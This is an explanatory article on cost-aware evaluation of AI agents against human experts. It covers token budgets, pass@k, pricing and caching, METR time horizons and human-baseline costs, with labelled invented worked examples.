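# Comparing AI agents with human experts, and with each other, at equal cost

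## Why a score needs a cost beside it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can work on a task over many steps. A coding agent fixing a bug, for example, reads the files, edits one of them, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The result is usually a single number, the share of tasks solved. Companies use these numbers to choose products, and governments use them to judge how dangerous a new system might be. But the number also depends on how much the testers spent while the agent worked. This makes it hard to compare an agent's score with that of another agent or a human expert if the two scores cost very different amounts to produce.

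### What goes into an agent's score

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. The software around it, the scaffold, supplies tools, memory and instructions, carries out the model's commands and returns the results. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, calls this software a harness, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes the confusion over the two words. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, changing only the scaffold makes a difference of up to 11% for the model GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

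Models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly a word or part of a word, and providers bill by the token. The cost of running a trained model on a task is its inference cost. An agent's inference cost can climb quickly because the scaffold keeps sending the model the history of its work. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgment, raising the limit on an agent's messages from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased its token use more than proportionally. The price per token is also an unreliable guide to the total cost. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents learn in unfamiliar environments, Kimi K3 cost more per token than Claude Sonnet 5 but scored higher at a lower total cost in the same scaffold, partly because it used 0.56 million tokens per episode, compared with Sonnet's 0.73 million.

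Spending more money can raise an agent's score in several ways. The model can reason at greater length before it acts, the agent can take more steps and so have time to notice and fix its mistakes, or the tester can let the agent start again from scratch. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, called pass@*k*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, at five times the cost. This gain is so easy to produce that *AI Agents That Matter* argued in 2024 for controlling cost in every agent evaluation.

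The formula assumes that somebody can recognise a successful attempt, which is easy when a program either passes or fails its tests but much harder for a legal memo. It also assumes that failures are due to chance, and often they are not. METR, a research organisation that measures how far AI agents can work on their own, runs each agent six times on each of its tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would raise its score towards two thirds and then add little, unless GPT-5 had a small chance of succeeding on some of the tasks it failed every time.

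The broadest measurement of these effects is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The study tested six models on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold, budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. Resubmission raised the share of tasks solved on every benchmark, by 6 to 17 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, resubmission added 25 points when the agent learned after each answer whether it was right, and 9 points when the same models answered the same questions without that feedback.

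### The curve of score against spending

Suppose a tester plots an agent's score against spending, with each step along the horizontal axis representing ten times as much money. At the lowest spending, the score is close to zero because the runs end before the agent has made much progress. The score then climbs until it reaches a plateau, where more spending adds almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues built such curves by recording how many tokens each run had used when it reached its best score, then averaging over all the runs. They treated growth as weak once the score rose by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens.

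The plateau begins at very different budgets on different benchmarks. The table shows their average gain from going beyond the budget that published evaluations typically use, or beyond the top of the range where typical budgets vary.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
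| TerminalBench | Work at a computer terminal | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The rows in the table are not directly comparable. The TerminalBench budget rose by barely a third, while the one for Humanity's Last Exam rose almost eightyfold. A small gain therefore need not mean a flat curve, and on TerminalBench all six models were still improving at the budget limit. The FrontierMath figure rests on twelve problems. The HealthBench curve is flat almost from the start, yet when the researchers graded it pass or fail and split the same tokens among ten separate attempts, the share of tasks with at least one pass rose from 50% to 78%. So when results plateau under one way of spending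 the budget, another way may still improve them.

Repeated fresh attempts give a baseline for judging whether a longer run is worthwhile. If an agent makes one group of *n* attempts at a problem and another of *m*, the best attempt is equally likely to be any of them, so the odds that it is in the first group are *n* to *m*. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, odds of ten to one correspond to 400 points, so making ten times as many fresh attempts adds 400 points whatever the problem. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) used this baseline to assess four agents on fourteen open-ended problems, with up to 100 million tokens per run. At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase because they were building on their own earlier work. At the largest budgets, all four were gaining less than that in the pooled results. They were still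 improving, but starting afresh would have been a better use of the tokens. On one packing puzzle, three parallel runs beat a single long run of the same total size by 264 points.

Averages can also hide how many models have stopped improving. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed ten models through 71 long research and engineering tasks. Average scores kept rising to the end, but the share of models still making progress on a given task fell from 83% in the first stretch to 48% in the last.

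AISI tested agents on two simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack on a company, and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by as much as 59%, with no levelling off. AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls the reported score in such a case a lower bound. A later and stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, did level off within 100 million tokens on the company network, at a high but not perfect score.

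### Two different questions

People use benchmark scores to learn what a system can do at any price and what it can do at a given price. The first matters when a single success would be dangerous. Somebody who wants to break into a power company's network needs to succeed only once, and a government or a rich criminal group may not care whether the attempt costs $50 or $50,000. The second determines whether an employer would use the system in place of a person, and how many copies of it someone can afford to run at once. It also matters for assessing danger, since McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at low cost are informative about misuse by people with few resources.

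To find out what is possible at any price, testers keep raising the budget until the score stops rising. They look for the best scaffold for each model and count a task as solved if any attempt solves it. They can fairly tell the agent whether its answers are right if a real user could check them too, for instance by running the code. METR's headline results are of this kind. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that METR runs its agents until performance has levelled off and does not worry much about overshooting. That is a sensible way to find the highest score, but some models ran far past the point where they stopped improving, so the total bill is useless as an estimate of what their performance costs. Ord compares the result to Formula 1, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical. Tests for dangerous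 capabilities also have the problem of choosing a budget that a real attacker might match.

To measure what systems can do at a given price, evaluators must set the same spending limit for every system in advance and count the cost of failed attempts. If the buyer cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, only the agent's final answer counts. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the first or last submission instead of the best, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Consistency may matter as well. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time completes three jobs in a row only 42% of the time.

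Testing at one spending limit is rarely enough, because another limit may give better value. The cost per success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. AISI found that on difficult security challenges, this cost falls at first as the budget grows, because very short runs almost never succeed. It later rises again, when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Testers have to vary the limit to see this. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), an accounting benchmark with a dollar cap on each task, raising the cap raised the scores, but under any one cap the tasks that used the most tokens had the lowest scores, because they were the hardest. Someone who saw results from only one cap could easily conclude, wrongly, that spending more lowers scores. Actual spending can also be well below the cap. With $50 available per task, models used 64.7%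 of it on average.

### An invented example

If agent A scores 60% on a benchmark at $1 a task and agent B scores 65% at $40 a task, a leaderboard that shows only scores ranks B first.

An employer with $1,000 to spend on tasks like these would get far more from A. The money buys 1,000 attempts by A, of which about 600 succeed, or 25 attempts by B, of which about 16 succeed. Each success costs $1.67 with A and $61.54 with B. If a human expert reliably does the same task for $50, A is much cheaper than the expert and B is more expensive, at least before the cost of checking the agents' work.

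On the other question, B's 65% is evidence that someone willing to pay $40 a task can get at least that far, and if the tasks were break-ins, the extra five points might be the ones that mattered. It doesn't show that B is more capable, because nobody has run A at $40 a task. That would pay for forty attempts by A at each task, which would solve nearly all of them if A's failures are mostly bad luck, but would leave it at 60% if it fails on the same tasks every time. B may also have reached 64% after the first $2 and gained only one point from the other $38. To find out which is more capable, a tester would have to run both agents at $1, at $40 and at a few amounts between and beyond. In a real case from December 2024, ARC Prize published two scores for one model, OpenAI's o3, at very different levels of spending.

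### Task length and the 50% time horizon

Comparisons between agents and people also need a measure of task size, most commonly the time a skilled person takes to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses this measure to define METR's best-known statistic, the 50% time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human time, at which the agent succeeds in half of its attempts.

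To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it uses estimates instead. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 that was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure is the time people need for the task, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The human times are probably longer than an employee's would be, because the professionals come to each task without the background that an employee would have.

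The estimates have become less certain as agents have improved. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

A time horizon doesn't include a price, but it depends on the agent's token budget. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a task takes a person, so the longest tasks are the first to exceed a fixed budget. On its security tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, measured at a stricter success rate of 80%. Across models released over the preceding year, horizons also rose about 60% faster with the larger budget.

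## Counting what an agent run costs

The most visible cost of running an agent is the model provider's bill. That bill covers several items at very different prices, which a total token count doesn't show. The bill also leaves out the cost of some of the tools and computers the agent uses, and of the people who set the agent up, supervise it and check its work.

### What the provider charges for

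Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Output tokens usually cost several times as much. List prices, which are quoted per million tokens before discounts, vary widely between models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents on data-analysis tasks using a wide range of models. At October 2026 prices, a million input tokens cost between $0.06 and $10, depending on the model, and a million output tokens cost between $0.40 and $50.

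Many models also write reasoning tokens to work through a problem before they answer. The provider charges for these tokens as output, even if the user never sees them. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a test in which models answer with emojis, Grok-4-Fast used an average of 295 output tokens per item in Bangla and produced fewer than three emojis. The other seven systems used 1.4 to 4.4 tokens per emoji.

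Since the scaffold keeps resending the history, much of an agent's input is text the model has already processed. Providers can store the results of that processing and charge much less for these cached tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding runs at Kimi K3's list prices, where a cached token costs about a tenth as much as a fresh input token, and an output token about five times as much. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens but 26.8% of the cost. Output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the cost.

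The largest cost in a run depends on the task. On benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost. For agents, input tokens matter much more. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified and found that input tokens drove the cost even with caching. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code.

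Not every provider records all of these items. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, the records for Gemini and GLM omitted cached tokens, so their costs are upper bounds. The study recalculated its results under two extreme assumptions about caching, and only one comparison changed direction. For one group of models, giving the agent a description of what the data meant had originally raised the cost by 10%, but it lowered the cost by 7% when every repeated passage was charged at the cached price.

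*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test on legal documents, calculated costs carefully. The study used the actual charge where the provider returned it with each request. For another model, it subtracted cached tokens from the input before applying the full price, and it did not add reasoning tokens to an output count that already included them. One of 360 attempts had no cost record, so the study reported the known subtotal and did not treat that attempt as free.

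### An invented run, from tokens to dollars

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 40 steps, starting with 15,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step the model writes 1,000 tokens, of which 700 are reasoning, and its tools return another 1,000. The scaffold keeps everything, so the history grows by 2,000 tokens a step. The model reads 15,000 tokens at the first step and 93,000 at the last, which adds up to 2.16 million input tokens over the run. It reads only 93,000 of these for the first time. The prices below are invented, but proportional to Kimi K3's.

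| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 93,000 | $3.00 | $0.28 |
| Cached input | 2,067,000 | $0.30 | $0.62 |
| Reasoning | 28,000 | $15.00 | $0.42 |
| Visible output | 12,000 | $15.00 | $0.18 |
| Total | 2,200,000 | | $1.50 |

Without caching, the same 40-step run would cost $7.08. Cost also grows faster than the number of steps, because later steps include a longer history. With caching, an 80-step run would cost $3.92, or 2.6 times as much as a 40-step run.

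### Failed runs, tools and people

The provider also charges for runs in which the agent fails to fix the bug, and these are often more expensive than successful runs. Bai and colleagues compared 230 problems that all eight of their models solved with 100 that none of them solved. The models generally used more tokens on the unsolved problems, by less than half a million for GPT-5 and by about two million for Kimi-K2. This is probably because models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task, so they keep searching and rereading files.

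Costs also vary between runs on the same problem. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every problem, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. A single run is therefore a poor basis for a cost estimate. Costs are hard to predict, too. When models forecast their own token use, their forecasts were too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with the real figures. Human judgments of difficulty did not predict token use much better. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a person less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task in the group expected to take over an hour.

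Suppose the hypothetical agent succeeds 60% of the time and a failed run costs $2.50. The average attempt then costs $1.90, and the cost per success is $3.17, more than twice the $1.50 cost of a successful run.

An agent may also need paid web searches, access to a database or a rented computer. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) needed hundreds of rented machines to complete 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks in a reasonable time. Some tasks needed only an ordinary processor, while others needed specialised chips with a lot of memory. The machine may cost a few cents for a bug fix, but it could easily cost more than the tokens if the agent trains models of its own. A human expert would need the same machine for the same work, so a fair comparison should include its cost for both or for neither. If machines and searches add $0.10 to each attempt by the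 invented agent, the average attempt costs $2.00 and each success $3.33.

Human time can cost far more than this. If an engineer who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt, that adds $10 per attempt and raises the cost per success from $3.33 to $20. Halving the price of tokens would then save only $1.58 per success. Automatic tests can remove much of the checking cost where they exist. A benchmark's grader checks the work for free, so an agent can look cheaper on the benchmark than it would be for an employer without such a grader. Companies can also overlook the cost of human time in their own accounts. *Reasoning-Model Arbitrage* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, gives the example of a system that handles a million requests a day and fails on 5% of them. That leaves 50,000 cases a day for people to deal with, and their time appears under staff costs instead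 of model spending.

Setting up an agent is mostly a one-time cost, so the setup cost per success falls as the agent completes more tasks. Kapoor and colleagues report that a single benchmark could take a person a week to set up before their shared software cut this to hours. If the invented agent takes two working days to set up and this costs $960, setup adds about $1 per success over a thousand successes, or $48 per success over twenty.

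### Dollars, tokens and other units

Dollars are the natural unit for comparing an agent with a human expert, because tokens, machines and working hours all have a price. But prices can change even when the agent stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release. A run with the same token counts still processed and produced as much text as before.

Token counts do not have this problem, and they work well for comparing two scaffolds that use the same model. They are less reliable across models, partly because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" came to between four and nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer. The differences are smaller over longer texts, at least in English and code. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026)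 found that the least efficient tokenizer produced 1.22 times as many tokens as the most efficient one for the same English text, and 1.09 to 1.21 times as many for programming languages. For Tamil and Khmer, the ratio was above five.

For a coding agent, the tokenizer is a modest source of error. A bigger problem is that equal token budgets favour large, expensive models, which need more computing power to produce each token. Kapoor and colleagues identified the models on the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both score and cost. Claude Opus 4.1, whose list price was more than seven times GPT-5's, was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when they measured cost in tokens, but for only one when they measured it in dollars.

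Counting computing operations, the individual calculations that chips carry out, takes the size of the model into account. A common approximation is that a model performs two operations per token for every parameter it uses, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, so a model that uses 500 billion parameters performs 50 times as many operations per token as one that uses 10 billion. This unit suits questions about technical progress because discounts and profit margins don't affect it. But developers often keep the size of their models secret, so outsiders have to guess. Operations are also an incomplete guide to the cost of production. *Token-as-a-Utility* calculates that, for one model on one chip, an output token costs 22.5 times as much to produce when the chip handles a single request as when it handles 70 at once, although the number of operations per token is about the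 same. The cost differs because the chip must read the model's parameters from memory in both cases, and 70 requests can share each read.

Elapsed time matters to someone with a deadline, or to a defender who has to respond to an attack. But it is a poor measure of expense, since ten agents running in parallel for an hour cost about as much as one running for ten hours. Elapsed time also depends on how busy the provider is. Kapoor and colleagues warn against relying on their own timings, because they ran so many agents at once that providers' rate limits may have slowed some of them.

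Actions or steps are easy to count and cap, and counting them can reveal wasted effort. In the study by Bai and colleagues, about half of the less economical models' file actions returned to a file the agent had already opened or edited. However, one action may read a short file while another starts a program that runs all day. Even when the actions are similar, a limit on steps is a poor substitute for a limit on spending. In the invented run, the last step costs nearly twice as much as the second because its history is much longer.

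### Which price to use

Even in dollars, the cost of a run depends on whose prices the evaluator uses. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compiles 21,024 posted prices for a price index and explains why buyers often pay less. Besides the discount for cached tokens, providers may offer lower prices for work that can wait, for customers who commit to a certain amount of use, and for large companies that negotiate their own contracts. Most of these contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large the discounts are or whether they are growing.

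Even the posted price of a model may not be unique. One model in Zhu's data had three prices at its release: a discounted launch price from its developer, a different figure for the developer's price on a site that collects prices, and resellers' prices on a marketplace. The twenty largest disagreements between sources in Zhu's data had a median gap of 48.4%. Most came from resellers that ran a model at their own price, and five came from out-of-date listings.

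One analysis of METR's data shows how much these choices can matter. For most models it had only each run's total token count, so it assumed a roughly equal split between input and output. It took prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. The prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the $3 and $15 that Anthropic charged directly.

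The same method would price the invented run at $39.60 instead of $1.50. Using Anthropic's prices would halve that to $19.80, and the rest of the error comes from ignoring the cache and overstating the share of output. The error in the real analysis was probably much smaller. Its equal split gave reasonable results on a few tasks whose exact cost METR had recorded, perhaps because METR counts repeated text differently in its totals. The analysis was also mainly about the trend across models, which a constant error would not affect.

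A blended price combines input and output prices in a fixed proportion, which raises a similar problem. Zhu's index uses three parts input to one part output. The coding runs in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* had about 27 parts input to one part output at low effort, and most of the input was cached. At Zhu's proportions, the invented run would cost $13.20.

Which price to use depends on the purpose. An employer deciding whether to use an agent should work from its own invoices. Someone comparing models for the public needs one rule for all of them, and Zhu's rule is to use a single sales channel for each provider. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses the lowest price from any provider, which comes closer to the least a buyer could pay. But the cheapest offer may not be for quite the same product. Kapoor and colleagues found that marketplaces can serve versions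 of a model with different numerical precision under one name. If a report dates its prices and lists each kind of token separately, readers can recalculate the cost with their own prices.

Subscriptions fit badly into any of these schemes because a flat fee has no fixed relation to the number of tokens used. Zhu's index excludes them. If someone pays $200 a month and completes 400 runs like the invented one, each run costs $0.50. With only 50 runs, each costs $4. At per-token prices, each run would cost $1.50 in both cases.

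### Cheap tokens and expensive tasks

A model with a low price per token can be expensive to use if it needs many tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists prices from September 2026, when Grok-4.20 cost $2.50 per million output tokens with or without reasoning, and GPT-5.6's price per token did not vary with reasoning effort. Raising the effort usually makes a run cost more because the model uses more tokens, but the list price doesn't reflect this.

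Such reversals are common among reasoning models. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites earlier work in which list prices gave the wrong order of actual cost in about a third of 336 comparisons. The main cause was the amount of reasoning on single questions, and extra steps and longer histories in agent runs. The earlier work tested each model at only one reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality, so it doesn't show which model offers better value.

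The ranking by list price matched the ranking by actual cost more closely in *Switchcraft* (2026), which measured the cost of eight models on short requests to use a tool. Only the two cheapest models changed places. Qwen-3.5-9B had a lower list price than GPT-5-nano but cost 29% more per request. Input accounted for 58% to 86% of the cost for most of the models, and every model received the same requests, so differences in how much the models wrote had less effect on cost.

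Some models consistently use more tokens than others. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that, among models of the Grok-4 generation, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. As a result, some of them cost more per question despite their lower prices. Bai and colleagues found that, when run as agents, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the gap remained on the problems that every model solved.

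Very large differences in price per token can still outweigh differences in token use. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, the basic agent cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM, about 150 times less.

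## Counting what the human expert costs

An agent's provider sends a bill for every run, but an employee who spends two hours on a bug leaves no such record. To find out what people cost, researchers need a human baseline, which is the time, success rate and pay of people who do the same tasks as the agent. The baseline depends on who those people are, what they already know and how researchers treat failed attempts.

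### How METR times its experts

For its 2025 study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. On the main set of 97 tasks, which take people between a minute and 30 hours, they worked in the same computer environment as the agents and could not use AI tools. METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. It paid them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. A program scored each attempt, and where partial scores were possible, METR set a target score that counted as success.

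The study used over 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On the main set, METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. The others failed, had problems such as forbidden AI use, or were on tasks outside the set. For 21 tasks, METR had to estimate the time from evidence such as informal test runs and the times for similar tasks. METR's collection has since grown to 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR typically has about four human attempts per task and uses an expert's estimate instead of measured times for 29% of tasks.

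Estimates can be far from measured times. METR gave its contractors four problems from SWE-bench Verified that annotators had expected to take less than 15 minutes. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Part of the gap is probably because the annotators assumed the engineer had already spent a few hours getting to know the code.

METR combines the successful times using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very long times than an ordinary average does. If three people take one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is 3.7. METR chose the geometric mean because it predicts agents' success better. But an employer pays for all eleven hours, so the ordinary average is the right one for a cost comparison.

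### Whose time, and at what price

METR priced an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a Google engineer at one grade divided by 2,000 hours. Ord's comparison uses $120 an hour, while ARC Prize has put the cost of having a person solve one of its puzzles at about $5. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) multiplied the time for each task by the median US wage for the occupation. Across 220 tasks from 44 occupations, the average task took 404 minutes and cost $361, or about $54 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that median wages probably understate the cost of their experts, who had 14 years of experience on average.

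On top of the wage, employers also pay for payroll taxes, insurance, equipment and management, and nobody spends every paid hour on tasks like those in a benchmark. If the Google engineer spent 1,500 of the 2,000 hours on such tasks, each of those hours would cost $191 in salary alone. A company deciding whether to hire someone should use the full cost. If it already employs the engineer and would pay the same salary anyway, an agent saves money only when the engineer has other useful work to do.

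A specialist charges more per hour but may need fewer hours. If a security specialist at $150 an hour finds a flaw in two hours and a general programmer at $60 an hour needs eight, the specialist costs $300 and the programmer, who is also more likely to fail, costs $480.

Knowing the code can matter even more than general skill. METR gave outside contractors several real problems from one of its own code repositories, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. In one case a maintainer needed five minutes and a contractor 81, and both solutions were good enough to use without changes. At $143.61 an hour, that fix costs $12 from the maintainer and $194 from the contractor, so an agent that produced it for $20 would cost more than the maintainer but much less than the contractor.

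This was a very small experiment, but it shows why a baseline that suits one purpose may not suit another. The contractors' times were a better guide to which problems the agents could solve, probably because the agents were also new to the code. A company with its own maintainers would still compare the agent's price with the cost of those maintainers. The maintainers in the experiment were also faster at checking the agents' work, taking 3.5 minutes per solution compared with 8 for the contractors, and agreed much more closely about its quality.

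Bonuses for speed can also distort the estimate of what the human costs. They encourage people to work faster than they would in an ordinary job, and perhaps to skip checks that an employer would want. If the evaluator multiplies the shorter time by a normal wage and leaves out the bonus, the estimate will be too low.

### An invented example with four human prices

Suppose an agent fixes one kind of bug at a cost of $20 per success. Automatic tests check the fixes, so this figure includes no human time. A maintainer who earns $60 an hour fixes the same kind of bug in one hour and always succeeds. With taxes, benefits and other expenses, the maintainer costs the employer $80 an hour. An outside engineer who also costs $80 an hour succeeds in 80% of attempts, and each attempt takes four hours whether or not it succeeds.

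| Human baseline | Calculation | Human cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer, wage only | 1 hour × $60 | $60 | 1/3 |
| Maintainer, full employment cost | 1 hour × $80 | $80 | 1/4 |
| Newcomer, successful attempts only | 4 hours × $80 | $320 | 1/16 |
| Newcomer, including failed attempts | $320 ÷ 0.8 | $400 | 1/20 |

The agent is the same in every row, but the cost ratio (the agent's cost divided by the human's) falls from one third to one twentieth. The first figure suits a company that already employs a maintainer and wants to know what an hour of that person's time is worth, and the last suits a company that would have to bring in someone from outside. Most of the drop comes from the extra hours the newcomer needs. The newcomer in this example is invented, and METR's contractors were even slower relative to maintainers.

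If people had to check the agent's fixes, a higher hourly cost would raise the agent's cost as well as the human's, so the ratio would fall by less.

### People fail too

An agent's cost per success includes the cost of its failed attempts. If the human figure covers only a single attempt, the comparison is unfair to the agent, because it assumes that the person never fails. The human cost per success is

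*C*ₛ + ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × *C*𝒻,

where *p* is the share of human attempts that succeed, *C*ₛ is the average cost of a successful attempt and *C*𝒻 is the average cost of a failed one. The fraction (1 − *p*) / *p* is the number of failures for each success.

Suppose four people who each cost $80 an hour try the same task. Two succeed after three hours each, and two give up after five hours each. The average successful attempt costs $240, and the average attempt overall costs $320. But the four people worked 16 hours in total and produced two successes, so the human cost per success is $640. If an agent's cost per success is $20, the cost ratio is 1/32. Using the average human attempt instead would give 1/16, and using the average successful attempt would give 1/12.

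Judging by METR's data, the correction could be substantial. If every attempt that METR left out of its main set had failed, and had taken as long as the successes, the human cost per success would be 1.6 times the cost of a successful attempt. The real factor is uncertain because METR left out some attempts for other reasons, and failed attempts may have been shorter or longer than successful ones.

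It is also unclear how often the same people would fail in a normal job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that the payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Others lacked the right expertise, got interrupted or got bored. METR was paying its contractors for up to eight hours, but when it calculated their 50% time horizon in the same way as for agents, it got about 1.5 hours, which it considers artificially low.

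These are good reasons not to use the raw failure rate as a measure of human ability, but leaving out failures makes a hard task look shorter than it is, because the people who succeed are often the ones who found it easiest. The effect is largest on METR's longest tasks, where often fewer than half of human attempts succeeded. An evaluator who records the time spent on failed attempts can report the human cost with and without those attempts.

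### Experts who use AI

All of these calculations assume that the human works alone, which has become less realistic. In 2025 METR began a new experiment on how much AI tools speed up experienced open-source developers. The 57 developers proposed their own tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they had to do without AI. METR (2026) reported that more developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not proposed some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

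Time was difficult to measure too, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who had been in its earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because AI is likely to help most with the people and tasks missing from the study. Anyone who wants an unassisted baseline in 2026 faces the same difficulties. People who still agree to work without AI may not be typical of their profession, and those who have come to depend on it may be slower without it than they used to be.

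An expert using AI can cost much more than the AI's bill alone. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who asks a model to do a task, reviews the result and does the work themselves if it isn't good enough. The expected cost is the model's bill, plus the cost of the review, plus the expert's normal cost multiplied by the chance that they have to do the work. For GPT-5 in 2025, the bill was less than a dollar, the review cost $86, the expert's normal cost was $361 and the chance of having to do the work was 61%. The expected cost was therefore about $307, so using the model reduced the cost by a factor of 1.18. Counting only the model's bill would have given a factor of 474.

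This calculation leaves out the cost of reviewing human work and the possibility that the expert's work is also unacceptable. If all human work also needed an $86 review, the factor would rise from 1.18 to about 1.24. The saving stays small because the expert still has to do most of the tasks.

Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, compared an agent running GLM 5.2 with experts who worked alone and with experts who used Claude, on the 220 tasks from GDPval. The experts who used Claude took about 23% less time than those who worked alone, and the agent matched or beat their work only about half as often. The researchers credited the agent with the value of the expert's time whenever it matched the expert's work, and subtracted what the agent cost to run. This net value per unit of energy was 70% lower in the comparison with experts who used Claude, although the agent's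 runs were the same. An AI model judged the work and agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons, so the exact figures are uncertain.

When an employer's staff already use AI, the agent should be compared with an expert who uses AI, and the human cost should include the price of the AI tools. But this assisted baseline changes whenever the tools improve. Zeinali and colleagues keep the unassisted expert as their main reference because it does not depend on a particular AI model. In 2026, an unassisted baseline is still useful for measuring the size of a task and for comparing agents released in different years, but it may be a poor estimate of what an employer would pay.

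### Reporting a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting the results of AI evaluations, asks evaluators who use human baselines to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. They should also report the participants' performance, the conditions and resources they had, and any differences between their test and the AI's. If the human result is neither an ordinary average nor the same measure as the AI's, the evaluators should justify their choice of measure, as METR does for its geometric mean.

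A cost comparison also needs the hourly rate, what that rate includes and the time spent on failed attempts. When there is no human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and to give another reference point, such as expert judgment or the scores of earlier models.

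## Ranking models by score and cost together

Once an evaluator knows what each agent and human expert costs, ranking two of them is easy if one is both cheaper and more accurate. If the more accurate one costs more, the evaluator can plot score against cost, as ARC Prize's leaderboard does, or combine the two into a cost per success.

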